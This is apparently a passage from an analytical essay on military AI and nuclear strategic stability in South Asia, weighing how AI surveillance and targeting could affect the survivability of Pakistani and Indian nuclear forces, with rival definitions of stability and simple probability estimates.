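The Pakistan Air Force opened its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) on 27 August 2020, four months after the SIPRI volume appeared. The air chief said he wanted to bring AI into the force's operations, according to Dawn. At the time, Quwa's *Pakistan Air Force Delves into Artificial Intelligence Development* noted that the scope of the centre's work was still unknown.

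Mirza and Mujahid (2025) write in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* that CENTAIC works on combining data from different sensors and runs a programme in cognitive electronic warfare, which uses machine learning to analyse an enemy's signals and help choose a response. In 2022, Pakistan's army set up a Cyber Command containing an Army Center of Emerging Technologies. The country's National Security Policy of the same year called for new technology to improve battlefield awareness, networks and electronic warfare.

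Newer announcements give little information about the technology. In August 2025 Pakistan created an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, leaving nuclear delivery to the Strategic Plans Division. Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025) found no public information on its structure, size or mission. In February 2026 the air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise that it said focused on AI and that it ran from a new command centre in Islamabad. CW Pakistan's *PAF Conducts 'Golden Eagle' Exercise Focusing On AI Enabled Operations* (2026) relays the military's statement, which, like most such announcements, is better evidence of the air force's aims than of its software's capabilities.

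Budgets do not show how far adoption has gone either. Janes breaks down Pakistan's 2025–26 defence budget into 846 billion Pakistani rupees for employees, 704 billion for operating costs, 663 billion for physical assets and 337 billion for civil works. AI spending could be under any of these headings, or in a separate programme that probably pays for weapons. Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance* describes the 2025 policy as mostly about jobs, research and public awareness.

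### What is left of the 2020 judgement

The most outdated premise in the expert assessments is that India and Pakistan had little military AI. India's army now uses AI to rank threats and combine intelligence, and it has bought swarms of armed drones. Pakistan has probably advanced too, but nobody outside its armed forces can say how far.

Roy's argument about procurement has held up better. Joshi cites the technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji, who wrote in 2026 that the procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a risk-averse culture still slow adoption. Mirza and Mujahid agree that India is putting AI into critical systems slowly, although they think it used AI successfully in the May 2025 fighting "despite being risk-averse". Indian officers also present caution as a policy. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems in 2025, calls the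 army's approach to AI "structured and cautious", according to The Northlines. In October 2024 the armed forces adopted a framework of risk-based standards for trustworthy AI.

India has adopted intelligence software and small drones faster than Roy's argument might suggest, but there is still no public evidence of machine learning in its nuclear weapons. This difference makes sense because an army can try out an intelligence application alongside its existing methods and drop it if it fails, but it can't experiment with a nuclear missile in a comparable way. One of the two obstacles Roy identified has weakened, since general-purpose AI models arguably amount to the further revolution he thought necessary. Procurement and official caution therefore account for more of the delay.

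Events have neither refuted nor confirmed the volume's conclusion that AI is unlikely to cause a nuclear war in South Asia. No nuclear war has occurred, but one crisis that stayed conventional is very little evidence about the next. The argument that the two countries have hardly any military AI no longer holds for India, and it could never be verified for Pakistan. Anyone who still accepts the conclusion now needs a different argument, based on how the two countries use AI and who checks its output.

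### Secrecy and mutual estimates

Several public sources provide information about Indian military AI. Ministers answer questions in parliament, committees publish spending figures, companies advertise their contracts and newspapers report delays. In Pakistan, the armed forces' press office supplies most of the information. Topychkanov concluded that outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as a new research centre or a phrase in a statement about a missile test.

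Some of this secrecy is deliberate. Feroz Khan explains that after the 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan published the outline of its command structure but kept its doctrine and the workings of its command system vague, so that India would have to work out the risks. The Strategic Plans Division controls what the public hears about nuclear matters. It also brought the services' cyber, surveillance, electronic warfare and space resources, where AI is most useful, under one of its directorates. As a result, an outsider who learns of a new Pakistani surveillance program may be unable to tell whether it serves the nuclear forces, the conventional forces or both.

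Imports make adoption harder to assess. Pakistan has bought armed drones from China and Turkey, and the manufacturers may know more about the drones' software than anyone can learn from Pakistani documents.

Analysts on both sides guess where this information is missing. Mirza and Mujahid report that the Indian defence analyst Pravin Sawhney believes Pakistan used cognitive electronic warfare against India in February 2019. But they also write that the programme belongs to CENTAIC, which opened 18 months later. Pakistan may have had an earlier, secret version, or Sawhney may have mistaken ordinary jamming for AI, and no public evidence settles which.

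Pakistani estimates of India can be just as unreliable, even with better sources. Mirza and Mujahid write that the swarm drones India acquired in 2023 can attack any target, "specifically nuclear delivery vehicles". Joshi lists tanks, artillery and bunkers as targets for what appears to be the same system. A drone that can find a moving tank might also find a missile launcher within its range, so the Pakistani fear has some basis, but Mirza and Mujahid present an inference about a possible use as a known feature. They also count a device that compresses speech for military radios as part of India's AI effort, and they cite a $1.25 billion Indian investment in AI that is a national programme, not a military one.

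They treat their own side's weapons similarly. They say that Pakistan's Shaheen-III, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of 2,750 kilometres, is "equipped with AI", but do not explain what the AI does. If they are right, Pakistan has put AI into a nuclear delivery system, which would be more significant than anything Sial reported in 2020. But they may mean only that the missile has advanced guidance. An Indian planner who reads the claim cannot find out which is true and has good reason to assume the worse possibility.

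## What strategic stability means to regional analysts

"Strategic stability" has several meanings, and a surveillance system that improves stability in one sense can reduce it in another. Indian and Pakistani analysts could therefore agree on every fact about each other's AI and still disagree about whether it makes their region less stable.

### SIPRI's definition and its rivals

SIPRI took its definition of strategic stability from Pavel Podvig's 2012 article "The Myth of Strategic Stability". The definition rests on each country's trust in its own deterrent, and it covers conventional, cyber and other threats to that deterrent as well as nuclear ones. Topychkanov also describes a narrower idea, first-strike stability, in which leaders on both sides have no reason to strike first with nuclear weapons and do not expect the other side to. He thinks this idea may still fit South Asia, but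 he is more doubtful about the broad versions of strategic stability developed since the Cold War, some of which include drug trafficking and climate change.

The narrow idea owes most to the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that fear of being attacked first can push a government to attack. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) develops this idea, starting from three senses of "strategic stability" identified by Edward Warner, a US arms control negotiator. In the narrowest, no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. In the second, nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all, and in the broadest they enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter from the PIR Center in Moscow, adopts the first sense and calls it one of the narrowest available. Acton defines stability more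 narrowly still, as a relationship in which neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

These differences matter in South Asia. Suppose Pakistan were losing a conventional war and fired a Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile, at Indian tanks, confident that the rest of its arsenal would survive. Its incentive to fire would count as instability in Warner's narrowest sense but not under Acton's definition, because Pakistan was not reacting to the threat of an Indian nuclear attack. Because of Pakistan's confidence in its arsenal, the incentive probably would not count under SIPRI's definition either. Yet some of the experts Topychkanov cites worry about this use of short-range nuclear weapons early in a conflict.

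Not all the contributors to his collection use SIPRI's meaning either. Sial comes close, writing that stable deterrence requires both sides to have credible nuclear forces that can survive an attack. Roy is more concerned with the "stability–instability paradox", in which nuclear weapons prevent all-out war but still allow smaller ones, and argues that any new development, even drones or information warfare, disrupts regional stability. AI that makes a border skirmish more likely is therefore destabilising by Roy's standard even if both arsenals are safe, but not necessarily by Sial's.

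### Topychkanov's comparison with the Cold War

In his own essay, Topychkanov compares South Asia with six features of the US–Soviet relationship listed in a 2009 study of nuclear escalation in the Middle East.

| Element | United States and Soviet Union | India and Pakistan in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual vulnerability, with rough parity | Both sides implicitly accepted it | Present |
| Arms limits | An agreed process | Missing |
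| Second-strike forces | More than enough on both sides | Mentioned only in passing |
| Crisis communication | Channels ready for use | Partial |
| Confidence-building measures | Helped to improve relations | Partial |
| Acceptance of rivalry | Both sides lived with it | No verdict |

*Mutual vulnerability*, or mutually assured destruction, means that each side accepts that a nuclear war would destroy it. Topychkanov finds this in South Asia, but the details he gives weaken his finding. He treats no first use as an essential part of mutual vulnerability, although Pakistan has never made that pledge. Many experts also doubted India's pledge in 2020, because India lacked effective second-strike forces and was building missile defences.

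India and Pakistan both promise "credible minimum deterrence", but they mean different things by it. India wants to stop any state from using weapons of mass destruction. Pakistan wants to prevent a major war in which India uses either weapons of mass destruction or conventional forces. The number of warheads Pakistan considers the minimum isn't fixed, and depends on the risk that India could destroy its missiles on the ground or intercept them in flight. An Indian interceptor built to stop Chinese missiles could therefore increase the number Pakistan thinks it needs.

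On *parity*, Topychkanov reports that optimists and pessimists among nuclear experts agree that neither India's government nor Pakistan's wants a large war. The pessimists still think a nuclear exchange is likely, given the repeated confrontations and weak control and warning systems. The low readiness of both arsenals in peacetime reassures the optimists. This is useful evidence about intentions but not much evidence about parity, since he does not compare the two arsenals. India and Pakistan have similar numbers of warheads, while China has more than three times as many as India.

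Arms limits are the clearest gap. Officials in New Delhi and Islamabad gave Topychkanov similar reasons for this. They said that each side more or less knows what the other can build, and that two countries committed to minimum deterrence have no interest in an arms race. He interviewed them in October 2011, and their reassurance was out of date by the time the essay appeared more than eight years later, since its introduction describes both countries expanding their stockpiles.

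The South Asian half of the essay has no section on second-strike forces, only a remark that India's were not yet effective. The omission is surprising because SIPRI's definition depends on whether each country trusts its forces to survive.

Crisis communication and confidence-building measures are slightly stronger. India and Pakistan have a military hotline and several agreements, including one to give advance notice of missile tests. But none of the agreements has a verification mechanism, and India froze the wider dialogue after the 2008 Mumbai terrorist attack.

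Topychkanov does not say whether India and Pakistan share the superpowers' *acceptance of rivalry*. Malinda Meegoda, the Sri Lankan contributor who wrote on autonomous weapons, gives some reasons to doubt that they do. India and Pakistan dispute a border, and India holds Pakistan responsible for terrorist attacks such as those in Mumbai, which are probably harder for a government to accept than a rival's missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart, and neither blamed the other for terrorist attacks at home.

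### China and the dispute over "South Asia"

Comparing the region with the Cold War also encourages analysts to look for two sides. The Indian objection to the term "South Asia" is that it leaves out a third, China. Topychkanov largely accepts this objection, acknowledging that strategic stability "in South Asia" describes the situation of Pakistan, whose doctrine centres on India, better than that of India. He still uses the term, and his six-part comparison deals almost entirely with India and Pakistan.

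The usual alternative is a triangle of India, Pakistan and China, in which India is a rival of the other two and they are partners. Roy notes that India is concerned about their deepening partnership. India's rivalry with China also affects the prospects for arms control with Pakistan. Pakistan would like a nuclear arms control agreement with India, according to Topychkanov. India is more interested in limiting China's arsenal, and China has shown no interest in exchanging data with India. A limit on India's arsenal that satisfied Pakistan could leave India feeling exposed to China.

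China focuses mainly on the United States. According to SIPRI's East Asian volume, Chinese experts at the institute's Beijing workshop were worried about American missile defences and fast, precise conventional weapons.

Pakistani analysts usually start from India's capabilities. Sial lists India's missile defences, its anti-satellite test, its longer-range cruise missiles and its potential to put several warheads on one missile as pressures on Pakistan, but does not discuss how far India developed them because of China. An Indian reader could fairly call this incomplete. But India's purpose in acquiring a weapon does not change what the weapon could do to Pakistan, and Pakistani planners have no guarantee that this purpose will stay the same.

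### One surveillance system seen from three capitals

If India bought and launched a group of satellites to watch China, with software that picks out missile launchers and military convoys in Tibet, the satellites would also pass over Pakistan.

Roy expects AI to help India combine data from many sources and follow events as they happen, which would give commanders better information and more time. In New Delhi, such a system looks defensive, because officials who can see that a Chinese convoy is turning back have less reason to assume the worst. Topychkanov similarly suggests that AI-assisted satellite imagery could help China, India and Pakistan interpret one another's actions correctly.

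Pakistan would see a threat to its mobile launchers, because software that recognises Chinese missile trucks might be retrained to recognise Pakistani ones. Sial expects Pakistan to respond to AI in India's nuclear forces by investing in stronger defences or in more mobile launchers that can avoid detection. It might do so even if the software worked badly.

Beijing's likely view is harder to establish. In the East Asian volume, Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, worries that AI could help the United States work out the routes and launch sites of China's mobile missiles. China's deterrent relies on an attacker never being sure of finding them all. The United States has far more weapons than India to use against whatever it finds, so Chinese planners might worry less about India's own missiles than about India sharing the images with Washington.

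Whether the satellites are destabilising depends on the definition of strategic stability. They may raise India's confidence and lower Pakistan's, and SIPRI's definition has no rule for weighing one against the other. Under Acton's definition, the answer depends on how Pakistan responds and why. If Pakistan built more launchers because it feared an Indian nuclear strike, the relationship would be unstable. If it feared only conventional missiles guided by the satellites, his definition would not strictly apply, although he says that a full description of stability must include conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces. In Warner's second sense of stability, the absence of armed conflict, the satellites could be stabilising if early warning helped India and China avoid a border clash.

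### Cai's "complex strategic stability"

Unlike Acton, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, broadens the concept. In the East Asian volume, she argues that the nuclear stability of the Cold War has developed into "complex strategic stability", a balance that covers all aspects of relations between states and involves many more countries than the two superpowers. Her main argument is that nuclear weapons protect only a country's core interest, avoiding a large-scale attack on its homeland. Its other interests depend on conventional forces, so a nuclear balance alone cannot make it secure.

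China and Russia gave this view official support in a joint statement in June 2016, which objected to treating strategic stability as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. According to Acton, many Chinese scholars had already concluded that the Cold War theory cannot apply directly to China and a much stronger United States, because they consider balance and symmetry essential to strategic stability.

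Cai divides the sources of stability into three groups. *Technical factors* are the size and quality of a country's nuclear and conventional forces. *Behavioural factors* are how states act, which can magnify or reduce the effect of those forces. *Institutional factors* are the rules and mechanisms that arise from states' dealings with each other and in turn influence their weapons and behaviour.

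AI is a technical factor, but Cai traces its effects along five paths: nuclear weapons, conventional forces, a country's wider economic and social strength, behaviour that leads to escalation, and anxiety about falling behind. A narrow analysis of the Indian satellites would focus on whether Pakistan's launchers could survive. Cai's approach would also cover whether India might act more boldly on the Chinese border, whether China might speed up its own AI programmes out of anxiety, and whether the three countries had any rules for handling an incident.

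One East Asian participant at the Beijing workshop suggested that every state in the region could be considered equivalent to a nuclear power because each affects strategic stability. Saalman repeats the idea in her conclusion to the volume, pointing to Japan's and South Korea's roles in missile defence and US extended deterrence. The comparison reasonably conveys their influence but is misleading about their capability, since neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own. Analysts can take South Korea into account without so broad a concept, because SIPRI's definition already covers conventional and cyber threats to another country's deterrent.

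The objection to Cai's approach is that a concept this broad cannot be tested. Acton had argued six years earlier that without an agreed definition, people debating missile defence or precision weapons end up arguing about different things, and the same problem applies here. Cai's account of how AI affects strategic stability includes better public services, such as education and care for the elderly. If all of this counts, almost any outcome fits the concept. An analyst could attribute a peaceful end to a crisis to trade, diplomacy, conventional forces or fear of nuclear war, and no observation would show that AI had made the region less stable.

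Analysts can apply Acton's definition by looking for the actions he lists. A government that feared a nuclear attack might use its weapons within days or even minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, redeploy them over months, or build more over years. In October 1969, for example, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Motives are often harder to establish than they were in that case. Acton suspected that concern about survival was one reason for China's nuclear build-up, but thought there was too little information to be sure.

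Cai partly addresses this in her chapter, where her tables break the five paths into smaller claims that researchers could examine separately. For example, AI in early warning may make an accidental launch less likely, while AI in missile defence lowers confidence in a second strike. She concludes that AI's effect on stability may be negative in most cases. However, she does not weight the claims, so the tables cannot show whether the gain from better warning would outweigh the harm from better missile defence. Cai and Dai (2022) later used a model to study the question in *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability*.

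The same difficulty arises in Cai and Zhang's more recent *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI* (2025), which covers countries outside the leading military AI powers. They class India as a "hedger" that buys software services flexibly, and South Korea as a "chokepoint controller" with a critical place in the supply chain. They find that such countries can restrain the great powers by making them depend on shared supply chains, but can also add to instability, for instance by shortening the time for decisions.

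Acton agrees with part of Cai's case. He thinks Cold War analysts focused too much on the technical features of weapons and neglected emotion, bad advice and miscalculation, partly because these were hard to quantify. Cai includes similar behavioural factors in her definition of stability, while Acton treats them as possible causes of a first strike. His approach is easier to test. Researchers could keep a narrow definition and treat Cai's factors as possible causes, checking, for example, whether anxiety about a rival's AI has ever led a government to disperse its missiles.

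## Whether AI could expose South Asian nuclear forces to a first strike

The main Pakistani argument against India's military AI is that better surveillance and targeting software might let India destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan could fire them. Indian analysts reply that India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, lacks the means for such an attack and has to plan for China.

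### The Pakistani argument

In Topychkanov's collection, Sial writes that Pakistan protects its nuclear weapons by hiding and moving them, and argues that AI would help India find them. Precise Indian missiles, including conventional ones, could then destroy them, and India's missile defences might stop the few missiles Pakistan still managed to fire. Fearing this, Pakistan would buy more mobile launchers, strengthen its defences or keep its weapons closer to launch. Sial thinks greater readiness would leave less time for decisions and make crises more dangerous.

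Most of Sial's evidence concerns weapons rather than software. India has put BrahMos cruise missiles on its Su-30 fighters, and in October 2018 it signed a $5.2 billion deal for Russian S-400 air defences. In 2019 it shot down one of its own satellites. Sial concludes that Indian doctrine has moved towards counterforce and pre-emption. AI makes each of these weapons more dangerous to Pakistan by helping India locate the launchers that its precise missiles would target.

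Zafar Khan, who heads the Balochistan Think Tank Network in Quetta, made a similar argument at CISS's April 2024 conference, the proceedings of which were published in November 2025. Khan thinks AI could make India more confident in attacking and more tempted to pre-empt, and could support a bid for regional dominance. But he doubts that such an attack would work. He expects Pakistan to find countermeasures, thinks autonomous systems probably couldn't find and destroy every target, and suggests that AI may help the defender more than the attacker.

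Sial therefore worries mainly that India could succeed, while Khan worries more that India might wrongly believe it could. More launchers would reduce the risk Sial describes, but they would reduce the one Khan describes only if India's leaders noticed them and concluded that a first strike would fail.

### Hiding and moving

SIPRI estimates that Pakistan has 126 launchers for land-based nuclear missiles and 36 nuclear-capable aircraft. The aircraft need runways, which India can easily locate, so hiding and moving forces mainly protects the missiles.

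Pakistan's mobile missiles are less protected in peacetime than the number of launchers suggests, because Pakistan stores the warheads separately. An attacker could target the storage sites, or the roads leading out of them, without finding every launcher. Sial values this separation as a safeguard against accidents and unauthorised use. But mobility gives full protection only after crews have collected the warheads and driven away, so Pakistan would have a reason to disperse its forces early in a crisis even if India had no AI. Image-analysis software might detect the crews as they collect the warheads and leave.

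Once a launcher is on the road, information about its location quickly goes out of date. Ten minutes after a satellite photographs a truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but even software that recognises the truck perfectly in one photograph cannot determine where it went next. India would need nearly continuous coverage by satellites or drones, and the drones would have to survive over Pakistan.

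According to CAPSS's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, an Israeli AI system called Tashan located Iranian missile launch points in real time during the 2026 war, so that Israel could strike the mobile launchers before they moved away. Tashan's reported success is worrying for any country that relies on mobile launchers, but it does not show that Israel could find launchers that have not fired, which a disarming first strike would require. A missile gives away its position when it takes off. Destroying the launcher afterwards prevents it from firing again, which is valuable in a long conventional war, but in a nuclear war the first missile would already be on its way.

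Pakistan cannot protect nuclear weapons by putting them on submarines until its sea-based missile is ready, and Sial worries that uncrewed underwater vehicles with AI could eventually make the submarines vulnerable too. She sees this as a future threat for South Asia, but thinks arms sales to India could bring it sooner.

### India's surveillance and precision

Pakistani commentators expect India to invest in the capabilities that Sial fears. A 2026 article in Dawn predicts that India will rely more on BrahMos missiles, AI-assisted targeting and satellites to support deeper air strikes that stay below the nuclear threshold.

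India has also publicized its progress. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) report that an Indian officer claimed 94% accuracy for an AI targeting system used in May 2025. They point out that at that rate, about one strike in 17 might be wrong, which could be disastrous if the target were a dual-capable missile.

The 94% figure probably measures how often the system was right about the objects it identified, not its chance of finding a Pakistani launcher. A system that marked 17 objects as launchers and was right about 16 would be 94% accurate in this sense, even if it missed another 50 launchers under camouflage or in tunnels. The missed launchers matter most for a first strike, and the Indian claim gives no information about them.

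Indian writers describe a military that is far from able to track every launcher. Vikramaditya (2026), a naval captain, argues that India lacks the networks, data standards and institutions to combine its separate capabilities into one AI-enabled system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that the May 2025 fighting showed India's need for persistent surveillance, which a hunt for moving launchers would require. The Indian services' failure to pool their data, which Joshi criticised, would make such a hunt especially difficult. For example, an air force drone might record a truck leaving a garrison while an army listening post picked up its radio, but neither report alone would be enough to aim a missile.

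This argument is a good reply to the claim that India could disarm Pakistan today, but it is less reassuring about the 2030s. Pakistan must now choose launchers that will stay in service for decades, while India is trying to fix the weaknesses Vikramaditya describes. India can also buy sensors and software from foreign suppliers instead of developing everything itself.

### A calculation with 20 launchers

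To be likely to destroy all of Pakistan's launchers in a first strike, India would need a very high chance of destroying each one. Suppose that Pakistan has 20 armed launchers in the field, and that India has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%, which leaves about an 88% chance that at least one survives. If India's chance against each launcher rises to 99%, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 18%.

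| India's chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one of 20 survives | Chance that at least one of 126 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 18% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 12% |

The right-hand column uses SIPRI's estimate of Pakistan's total number of land-based launchers. With that many, even a 99% success rate against each launcher would probably leave at least one intact. The smaller number still matters because only a few launchers might be armed and in the field if an attack came early in a crisis.

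India would have to find a launcher, hit its location before it moved, and destroy it. A 99% chance of doing all three would require about a 99.7% chance of success at each step. AI could help most with finding the launcher and could speed up the strike, but it would not make a warhead more destructive or a tunnel easier to penetrate.

The weakest assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. All 20 might use the same camouflage, radios and procedures, and India might use the same software to look for all of them. If the software could detect launchers despite the camouflage, it could expose all of them at once. If Pakistan found a way to evade it, India might miss them all. In the extreme case, India would have a 90% chance of finding and destroying all 20 and a 10% chance of destroying none. Each launcher would still have a 90% chance of being destroyed, but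 the chance that at least one survives would fall from 88% to 10%.

Assuming that India would have to find each launcher independently therefore makes Pakistan's force look safer than it may be. Pakistan's planners could make the assumption more realistic by hiding launchers in different ways, so that one Indian breakthrough would not reveal them all. India would also have to strike nearly every launcher at the same moment, because the first explosions would warn the remaining crews to move or fire.

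No one in Islamabad knows the true percentage. A planner who believes it is 99% would calculate an 82% chance of losing the whole field force, and may want to disperse or fire before the attack arrives. That pressure is just as strong if the real figure is 90%. If Indian leaders also believed the figure was 99% when it was really 90%, they might attack expecting to succeed and would most likely face nuclear retaliation.

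### Missile defence after a first strike

India's interceptors would have little chance of stopping an undamaged Pakistani arsenal, but they could matter much more against the missiles that survived an Indian first strike. Suppose that each of the 20 launchers has one missile and that India has a 70% chance of intercepting each missile, again independently. If Pakistan fired all 20 before India attacked, about six would get through. If India attacked first with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of at least one missile getting through would be about 46%. If India's chance of destroying each launcher were 99%, that figure would fall to about 6%.

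This is why Pakistani analysts treat missile defence as part of an offensive strategy, even though India can truthfully call it defensive. The effect depends on the interceptors working, and Sial's evidence that they would is mixed. She takes the 2019 anti-satellite test as proof that India could also target Pakistan's long-range missiles. But in that test India chose when to shoot at a satellite on a predictable orbit, whereas a Pakistani missile would arrive within minutes, at a time of Pakistan's choosing and perhaps with decoys.

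AI could help both the attacker and the defender in missile defence. Dmitry Stefanovich, who wrote about Russia in Topychkanov's collection, explains that a defender has to tell real warheads from dummies and predict their paths. AI might improve that sorting, but it might also make a dummy behave like a warhead or vary a real warhead's course. Zafar Khan expects countermeasures to follow each new technology, which is plausible in this case. Pakistan also has nuclear-capable cruise missiles, which India's ballistic missile interceptors were not designed to stop.

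### Swarms and the "primitive atomic bomb"

In the same collection, the retired Indian admiral Sanatan Kulshrestha argues that new conventional weapons may cause as much damage as a "primitive atomic bomb" but without the radiation. His example is a swarm of cooperating drones carrying nanoenergetic explosives, which react very quickly because their tiny particles have a large total surface area. He thinks such swarms could replace tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

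Kulshrestha expects the explosives to double the power of existing weapons, but elsewhere in the essay he cites a prediction that they could match current explosives with as little as a hundredth of the mass. The second estimate looks implausible, because smaller particles release their energy faster but do not contain a hundred times as much.

In *Nanoenergetic Materials (nEMs) in Conventional Ammunition*, Kulshrestha describes a Russian bomb, tested in 2007 and said to be the most powerful conventional bomb in the world, with an effect equal to 44 tons of TNT. India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests reached up to 12 kilotons, according to SIPRI. It would take more than 270 of the Russian bombs to release that much energy.

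Drones carry far less. If each had 5 kilograms of an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, matching 12 kilotons would take 1.2 million drones. That comparison is unfair to Kulshrestha, because a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on the area closest to it, while many small ones can be spread out. The area a blast damages grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so about 11,000 perfectly spaced drones could cause blast damage over as much ground as one 12-kiloton bomb. The Indian air force's order was for 200 AI-powered swarm drones. Even 11,000 would not reproduce the bomb's intense heat.

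Experience with similar weapons also suggests damage on a smaller scale. In *High Energy Materials*, Pal (2026) recounts that US Marines fired more than 1,000 rounds of a powerful enhanced-blast weapon in Fallujah in 2004 to clear insurgent-held buildings. The rounds were effective against individual buildings, but even all of them together were not comparable to an atomic bomb.

Kulshrestha also discusses miniature nuclear devices weighing a few kilograms, with yields of up to tens of tonnes of TNT. He suggests that their owner could launch a devastating assault without breaking the taboo on a first strike. This is unconvincing, because an explosion that uses fission material is a nuclear explosion however small, and the country it hit would have no reason to treat it as conventional.

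His claim about mass damage is therefore greatly exaggerated for any swarm that India is likely to have soon. But India would not need to devastate a city to disarm Pakistan, since a few kilograms of explosive could wreck a missile truck. The Indian army's drone swarms might reach the Nasr missile, whose short range keeps it fairly near the border, but most of Pakistan's other missiles can stay much further back.

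### Would India strike first?

An Indian commentary published by the World Economic Forum (2019) calls counterforce a "fantasy", arguing that nothing could prevent retaliation and that even a few nuclear weapons would be devastating. It adds that first use would make sense only for a country that faced certain death anyway, which India does not. The former diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that India is larger and more successful economically than Pakistan, so it has a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear.

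Pakistani analysts, including Zafar Khan, answer by quoting Indian officials. Their best-known example is Shivshankar Menon, a former national security advisor. Menon wrote that India might find it useful to strike first if a nuclear-armed state had declared that it would certainly use its weapons and India were certain a launch was imminent. He also wrote that Pakistani use of tactical nuclear weapons would open the door to a "massive Indian first strike". A Stimson Center commentary argues that Menon's book, taken as a whole, supports India's no-first-use pledge.

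Menon's second passage is compatible with India's no-first-use pledge, since Pakistan would already have used nuclear weapons. But it describes an attempt to destroy the rest of Pakistan's arsenal, so even a Pakistani planner who fully believed the pledge would have a reason to worry about India's targeting. The first passage is an exception to the pledge, although a narrow one, because India would have to be certain that a launch was imminent. AI could widen that exception, since software that combined many signals into a high-confidence warning might make India's leaders feel certain without good grounds.

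The larger gap in the Indian reply is that no first use applies only to nuclear weapons. India could attack Pakistani launchers with BrahMos missiles or drones without breaking its pledge. In May 2025 it used conventional weapons against bases that probably had nuclear roles, although those were fixed targets. Some Indian analysts want more weapons of this kind. Takshashila Institution's *The War of Disruption* (2026) recommends a conventional rocket force as India's main instrument, along with a large drone force and better means of destroying air defences.

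Sood's argument about India's interests is stronger than the argument from the pledge, because it applies to conventional attacks too. A country that wants to avoid nuclear war has little reason to start destroying its opponent's nuclear forces. But Sood also observes that India has not become less willing to take risks, and that it wants to show that it can punish Pakistan for terrorism. India might attack a base for a limited conventional purpose and destroy nuclear-capable missiles there. Pakistan could then mistake the attack for the start of a disarming strike.

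### Fear of losing the second strike

Manpreet Sethi, an Indian analyst at CAPSS, argues in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026) that AI can help a military both locate nuclear forces, by combining data from many sensors and recognising patterns, and attack them. Sethi notes that mobile missiles and even submarines might become easier to track. A government that expected to lose these weapons could keep them on high alert or build systems to evade detection. She also warns that a country far behind in AI might threaten to escalate early.

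Sethi does not apply the argument to India and Pakistan, but it closely matches Sial's. Sethi, an Indian analyst at an institute backed by the air force, accepts the same mechanism, which shows that the Pakistani argument is not merely a complaint about India.

They differ over what the attacker would do. Sethi argues that deterrence remains partly protected because no government can be certain that a first strike would disarm its opponent. She says a leader who forgot this would be making "a huge miscalculation". In the example with 20 launchers, she would point out that even a 99% success rate against each launcher would leave India with an 18% risk of nuclear retaliation, which no sensible Indian government would accept to win a limited war.

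She is probably right about that, but for Pakistan the same 18% means an 82% chance of being unable to retaliate with those launchers. Uncertainty can therefore restrain the stronger side while frightening the weaker one. The danger is greatest if the weaker side also believes that an attack is coming anyway.

Sial warns that governments react to what they believe about a rival's AI, and this applies to all these estimates. Pakistan might buy launchers to escape an Indian targeting system that barely works. India would see the new launchers without knowing that Pakistan bought them out of fear. An Indian announcement of 94% accuracy, which may have been meant for a domestic audience, could affect Pakistani plans as much as a real improvement would.

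Pakistan has two main ways to respond. It can deploy more launchers and spread them out, which makes a successful attack less likely without requiring anyone to fire quickly. If each launcher had a 99% chance of being destroyed, doubling the 20 launchers to 40 would raise the chance that at least one survives from 18% to 33%. However, more crews would be handling nuclear weapons further from central control. Pakistan can also raise readiness, which protects the weapons by letting crews fire them sooner, but that also makes mistakes more dangerous.

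So far there is little public sign of higher readiness in peacetime. Six years after Sial's essay, SIPRI still judged that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its launchers. India may have raised its readiness first, through submarine patrols. The Pioneer's *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI* calls these patrols a massive departure from decades of separate storage.

In *CISS Strat View 2026*, Abdul Moiz Khan (2026) argues that this change could push Pakistan to follow. He sees a "use-it-or-lose-it" dilemma and suggests Pakistan could consider launching on warning, before Indian missiles landed. Pakistan's deterrent would then depend on its warning system, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

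He also estimates that India could deploy up to 72 warheads, which seems too high. He assumes that all three operational submarines carry the short-range K-15 missile, with three in each tube. According to SIPRI, only the oldest submarine carries it, and India is equipping the other two for the larger K-4, which takes up a whole tube. That would reduce the number of warheads on submarines from 48 to 24, and the total from 72 to 48.

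He argues for higher readiness by citing India's submarines, sealed missile canisters and supposed interest in counterforce, and he never mentions AI. If Pakistan puts its forces on higher alert, AI may be one reason among several, and restraint in military AI would not remove the others.

### China and India's own forces

India also has to worry about its own second strike. SIPRI estimates that India has 88 launchers for land-based nuclear missiles. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres, and SIPRI estimates that only a third of them have a nuclear role. China could use the other 200 or so to threaten Indian missile bases with conventional warheads without breaking its own no-first-use pledge. China would want to keep many of them for a war with the United States, but Indian planners cannot count on that.

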